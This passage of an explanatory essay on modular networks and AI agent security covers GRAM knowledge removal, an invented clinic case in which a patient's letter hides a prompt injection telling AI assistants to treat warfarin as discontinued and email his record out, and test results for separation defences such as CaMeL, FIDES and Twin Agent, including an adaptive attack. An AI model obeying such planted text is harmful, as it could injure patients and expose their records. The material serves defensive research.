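GRAM's result was also irregular at the largest size, where it scored 1.51 on the virology it was supposed to keep. The researchers attribute this to changing how they combined training batches without then reducing the extra sampling of special text. They ran the two largest sizes only once each.

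### Several modules, and half the labels

GRAM and LoRA adapters performed similarly with one domain switched on, but GRAM did better with all four. Its virology score fell from 0.99 to 0.95, while the adapters' fell from 0.95 to 0.78. On general text, GRAM went from 0.96 to 0.90 and the adapters from 0.95 to 0.76. GRAM never trained with more than one module on, and Roland and colleagues do not know why its modules combine better. They report results for six of the 16 configurations (none, each module alone, and all four), so pairs and groups of three remain untested.

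GRAM also worked better when labels were missing. In a trial with 400-million-parameter models, the researchers hid the labels of half the training text. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. With GRAM, the researchers ran and trained the core and all the modules on it, hoping that absorption would concentrate the learning in the right module. With all modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the special domains, compared with 0.85 for each of the other methods. A lower score is better here because the aim is to remove the capability. Further training on those domains raised GRAM's score to 0.76, still below the other methods' scores.

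This is GRAM's main advantage over filtering apart from cost, because accurate labels are hard to get. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. In Roland and colleagues' trial, however, labels were missing regardless of content. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in unfamiliar terms, and absorption might work less well on those.

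### Limits of the evidence

Half the text still had correct labels in that trial, and all the other GRAM experiments used fully labeled text. GRAM also has to be part of a model's training from the start, so it can't remove knowledge from a model that was trained without it.

The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program. They also did not train any of the models to follow instructions. Such training might weaken the separation, for example if examples of answering biology questions also taught the core some virology.

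Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that adding it to a production system would take considerable work, and they have not tested it on models as large as the leading ones.

### Missing knowledge supplied in the prompt

Even if deletion works perfectly, a user may be able to put the missing knowledge back by pasting virology papers into the prompt. The model can still read and reason in general, which may be enough for it to use them. Shilov and colleagues report that earlier experiments showed filtered models are vulnerable to this, and they expect the same of SGTM. Since GRAM imitates filtering, it probably shares the weakness.

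A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a broader version of the objection under the announcement by Roland and colleagues, asking whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that the developer of a closed model can monitor what users supply and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. The attacker would also need more resources to supply the knowledge, since the model might have to read millions of tokens that another model would already have learned.

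The first part of the reply does not help with a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run it without monitoring. Whether the second part holds depends on what knowledge was removed. A short laboratory protocol fits easily into a prompt, but the background needed to notice that a step has gone wrong may not. Removal therefore protects better against users who lack expertise than against those who know which papers to supply.

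### Knowledge that a developer can label

GRAM only partly passes the removal test. Deleting a module removes most of what the special text added and leaves general performance nearly unchanged, but the model keeps what it learned about the same subject from other text. Removal therefore works best for knowledge that appears in distinctive text and almost nowhere else, such as Lisp or possibly a company's private code. Virology and cybersecurity overlap more with general knowledge, and Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. An ability such as planning or persuasion would be even harder to remove, because it appears in all kinds of text and a developer could hardly label every example.

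Like a single expert, a GRAM module cannot be used alone, but the core and one module together form a working model, similar to EMO's reduced models.

None of the experiments replaced a module with one from another team. Replacement might be difficult because the modules and the core train together and adapt to one another. A LoRA adapter is a better candidate for replacement because its base model is frozen before anyone trains the adapter.

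A module's label and data set partly specify what it should do. A tester can check whether switching on the virology module improves predictions of virology text, but not whether the module's output vector is correct.

Each module also has access to information beyond its domain. In use, it reads the whole residual stream. In training, a fifth of the general batches included a randomly chosen module, so each of the four learned from roughly 800 million tokens of general text, far more than the 40 million in its own domain.

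GRAM comes closer to limited authority than most of the designs so far, because an operator can decide which users get which module. A module's strength is also adjustable, since raising its switch from 0 to 1 gradually restored the ability while general performance stayed the same. But these permissions apply to the user, and the module has no memory, budget or permissions of its own. Anyone who steals the complete set of weights can also switch every module on.

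## One assistant built as three services and as one modular network

Better training would not give a network's modules their own permissions or memory, as an invented example can show.

A small clinic wants an assistant to summarize medical literature, schedule appointments, and check new prescriptions against the drugs a patient already takes. Mr Hale, a patient who takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, sends the clinic a letter. He wants to move his appointment, asks for ibuprofen for his back, and wonders whether exercise would help. He has also pasted in advice from a website without reading it to the end. It ends with instructions for any AI assistant to treat warfarin as discontinued and to email the patient's full record to an outside address.

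Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, so the first instruction could injure Mr Hale. The second would expose his private data. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attacks that hide instructions in text a model reads.

### Three services and one letter

In the first version, the clinic uses three separately trained systems, each with its own log.

| Service | What it receives | What it returns | What it may do |
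|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | A research question | A summary with references | Search medical journals |
| Scheduling | A patient number and a preferred time | A confirmed time or "not free" | Read and change the calendar |
| Prescriptions | A patient number, a drug and a dose | "No problem found" or "ask a pharmacist" | Read medication records |

Another model, the reader, turns the letter into a form for each service. The reader has no access to records, the calendar or email. An ordinary program adds the patient number from Mr Hale's account, passes the forms to the services and sends a standard confirmation to his usual address.

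Even if the reader treats everything in the letter as true, it can't email the record, because it was never given the record and no service can send email. The letter's claim about warfarin has no effect either, because the prescription form has no field for current drugs. The prescription service looks them up in the clinic's records, finds warfarin and returns "ask a pharmacist".

The clinic has limited the harm the letter can do, but the reader is still as easy to deceive as before. The letter could make the reader write "paracetamol" instead of "ibuprofen", or choose a time when Mr Hale is away. The research question is free text, so the reader could also put private details from the letter into it.

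### The same letter in one network

In the second version, the clinic uses one network with a group of experts for each job. This example assumes that training went better than it did for any real model, making each group so specialized that the clinic can delete one without harming the other two jobs. The network runs as a single process, a running program with its own memory and permissions. Its context, the text it can read, contains the letter, Mr Hale's record and the calendar. It can search journals, change appointments and send email.

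The router mostly sends dates to the scheduling experts and drug names to the prescription experts. But attention can carry the effects of the planted instructions into the vectors of later tokens, whichever experts process those tokens. If the network then writes a request to email the record, the program around it receives only the finished request, with no record of which experts contributed, and sends the email with the permissions of the whole process.

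A well-trained model would probably ignore the instructions, but nothing outside its weights stops it from following them, even if its modules are perfectly specialized. The clinic could remove the email tool, but the process would still need permission to read records, change the calendar and search journals. The network could still leak the names of Mr Hale's drugs in a search query.

### A contract for text and a contract for vectors

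An interface contract states what a component accepts, what it returns and what it does when something goes wrong. The prescription service accepts a dose and the name of a drug on the clinic's list, and returns one of two answers. If it can't find the patient's record, it must return "ask a pharmacist". Testers can give the service combinations with known answers, such as warfarin and ibuprofen, and reuse those tests if the clinic changes supplier.

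A program can enforce the form of an answer, but only testing can show how often the answer is right. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design for AI agents that uses this kind of contract. In FIDES, a planning model can query a second model about whether an email requests a meeting, and restrict the answer to yes or no. The second model then cannot pass on an instruction from the email, but a deceptive email could still make it answer incorrectly.

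A contract for an expert could require it to accept 4,096 numbers and return 4,096 numbers. A program could easily check this, but nearly every wrong output would pass. Testing for correctness would require knowing which numbers the expert should return for a token in Mr Hale's letter. The right numbers depend on what the other experts add and how later layers use the sum. The clinic can write a useful contract for the whole network, which takes in and returns text, but not for the scheduling experts inside it.

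### A message and a shared context

The scheduling form limits how much the reader can pass on. If it offers 40 possible times, the reader's choice carries at most about 5.3 bits of information, too little for a medical history. An expert's input has far more room. With 16 bits for each number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold 65,536 bits:

$$\log_2 40 \approx 5.3, \qquad 4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536$$

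The vector for a date in the letter won't contain much about Mr Hale's health, but the architecture allows it to contain some. By contrast, the scheduling service never receives the names of his drugs, so no error in its weights can reveal them.

Saltzer and Schroeder described this risk in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), warning that every mechanism shared by several users is a potential path for information between them. They were writing about people sharing a computer, but a network's shared layers connect its experts in the same way.

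Running services separately does not by itself limit what information each one receives. *PlanTwin* (2026) points out that the usual sandboxes for coding agents restrict what an agent can do, but the model that plans its actions still sees raw files. The clinic would have a similar problem if it sent the whole letter to all three services. Each would have narrow permissions, but all three would receive the information about Mr Hale's back.

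### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and narrows the search for its cause. If Mr Hale's appointment disappears, the clinic can start with the scheduling service's log, because no other service can change the calendar.

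A computer can enforce such limits without understanding what a program is trying to do. In a simple scheme that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a hardware register holds the first memory location a program may use (the base) and the size of its range (the bound). The hardware checks every access:

$$\text{base} \le \text{address} < \text{base} + \text{bound}$$

If the base is 5,000 and the bound is 1,000, an attempt to read location 6,200 fails. Only a supervisor program can change the register, so the running program can't give itself more memory. Permissions for files and tools work the same way, because they are checked outside the program by code the program can't rewrite.

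Three services in three processes can each have their own memory and credentials. The three expert groups share one process, so memory and credential checks treat them as a single program. These checks could hardly separate the groups, because each group needs vectors that the others helped compute.

The difference also affects shutdown. If the scheduling service starts deleting appointments, the clinic can stop it and revoke its credentials while the prescription checks continue. In the modular network, an engineer can switch off the scheduling experts, but the process keeps its permission to change the calendar. The router will send the tokens to other experts, which may still produce a request to delete an appointment. Removing knowledge from the weights, as GRAM does, also leaves that permission in place.

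### What separation achieved in tests

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the model that plans actions from the model that reads untrusted text. The planner sees the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. The second model has no tools and reads emails or web pages only to supply values that the plan needs. An ordinary program then carries out the plan.

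*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting guarantee control-flow integrity. The plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. At the clinic, a plan to read the letter, move the appointment and check the drug would have no step for emailing a record, and nothing in the letter could add one. The guarantee does not cover the values the plan receives, so a false answer from the reading model can still make the plan take the wrong branch.

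In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of this protection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office work, travel, banking and Slack messages while attackers plant instructions in the data. They also tested agents on fixing software bugs, with instructions planted in the bug reports.

| Test and design | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
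|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software, no defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software, no messages between models | 0% | 0% |
| Software, Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed half as many tasks as the undefended agent. To save computation, Hu and colleagues allowed it 3 attempts at a plan instead of the usual 10, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to CaMeL. They put the completion rate in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%.

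Separation went too far in the software test because the model that could change the code received no information from the bug report, so it had no description of what to fix. Twin Agent lets the reading model send short hints (at most 100 characters in this test), and a detector blocks suspicious ones. The hints restored the lost performance at about twice the cost of the undefended agent. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, however, completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

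Twin Agent also has no formal guarantee. When the researchers designed an attack specifically against it, they could make the reading model copy out any hint they liked. The separation still stopped most attacks on the whole system, but 11 of 232 succeeded.

Costa and colleagues tested model separation and action checks independently. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text from the planner unless the planner requests it. A program can also apply a fixed policy before each action, for example by blocking a bank transfer if the planner has read untrusted text. The table gives the number of successful attacks on AgentDojo, excluding cases the researchers considered harmless or wrongly scored, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

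| Design | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped all the attacks, even for the ordinary agent. Separating the models without those checks still let 21 attacks through, because the planner could still read the untrusted text. With the checks in place, separating the models made the agent more useful. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more of its tasks on average than the ordinary agent, though it did much worse on travel tasks.

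Such designs can also save people time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents tracking where their data came from needed human approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an ordinary agent, while completing the same share of tasks.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents' plans need many more branches, because the planner has to account in advance for every pop-up and login page without seeing the screen. They report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance if a task counts as completed when any of five attempts succeeds, and 28% on the first attempt. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

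### A guarantee that does not depend on the weights

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about agents whose every action passes through a monitor. The proofs compare the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an injection can't help an attacker distinguish any two secrets that the attacker couldn't already distinguish through the reference agent.

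One theorem shows that the monitor can achieve this by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could use, no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text. At the clinic, the agent would lose its email tool as it opened Mr Hale's letter. Waiting until it had also read his record would be too late, because the injected email could go out in between. Withdrawing the tool would also prevent the agent from emailing him a confirmation afterwards.

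The theorem holds even if the model obeys any text it has read, as long as each planted instruction leads to a single action and the timing doesn't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's responses. It therefore doesn't depend on how well the model is trained. It does require that a trusted program run the plan and that the monitor control every tool and every source of untrusted text. Those are properties of the software around the model, so specialized experts could not supply them.

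### Services that fail together

One objection to the three-service design is that separate services can still depend on one another. If the record system goes offline, the prescription service can only return "ask a pharmacist", and people soon have to wait for the pharmacist. If someone gives the reader permission to update medication records, the false claim about warfarin can enter the record and cause the prescription service to give a wrong answer, even though that service is working correctly.

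Approvals can also become circular. Suppose the prescription service approves a risky drug combination if the patient has a doctor's appointment, on the assumption that the doctor will review it. The scheduling service replaces a doctor's appointment with a quick collection slot if the prescription service has approved the drugs. Each service relies on the other, and no doctor sees the prescription.

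Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys, because when different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident or deception can open the lock. The clinic's two services only appear to work this way. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a warning about the same problem in an industry analysis, which found that separation breaks down because agents can route approvals through one another.

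Separate systems can also fail together if they share a base model. Suppose the clinic adds a second system to review prescriptions, and each system misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their errors are unrelated, both systems miss one in 10,000 dangerous prescriptions. If half of each system's errors come from a flaw in the shared base model, both miss about one in 200.

This objection is correct, so besides dividing the assistant into services, the clinic has to control what each service accepts from the others. It can at least find the connections between services by reading the interfaces and logs, and it can remove the rule about collection slots without retraining anything. In the modular network, the prescription and scheduling experts influence each other through vectors that are harder to edit.

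### Running an expert group as its own process

A defender of modular networks could reply that the clinic should extract the scheduling experts, with a copy of the shared layers, and run them as a separate program. EMO's reduced models show that this is technically possible. The extracted model could receive only the scheduling form, access only the calendar and keep its own log. It would then have a contract at its interface, limited information when it runs and limited authority.

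To see where these properties come from, compare the extracted model with the complete network in the same two settings.

| Model | Setting | Can it email Mr Hale's record? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | Process with all tools and data | Yes |
| Extracted scheduling model | Process with all tools and data | Yes |
| Complete network | Process with the scheduling form and calendar only | No |
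| Extracted scheduling model | Process with the scheduling form and calendar only | No |

The answer depends on the process rather than the model. The extracted model might write a worse email, but it would have the record and permission to send the email. This fits Drexler's argument for restricting information and resources at a system's boundaries.

The experiments on FIDES had already separated these two factors. In most of them, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the planner and as the model that reads untrusted text. The two roles had identical weights but different inputs and tools, and the policy checks still stopped every attack.

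Extraction could reduce the memory needed for this kind of separation. Three complete copies of EMO would have 42 billion parameters in total, while three reduced versions with 32 experts per layer would have about 12 billion. A clinic with one small server might be able to run the reduced versions but not the complete ones.
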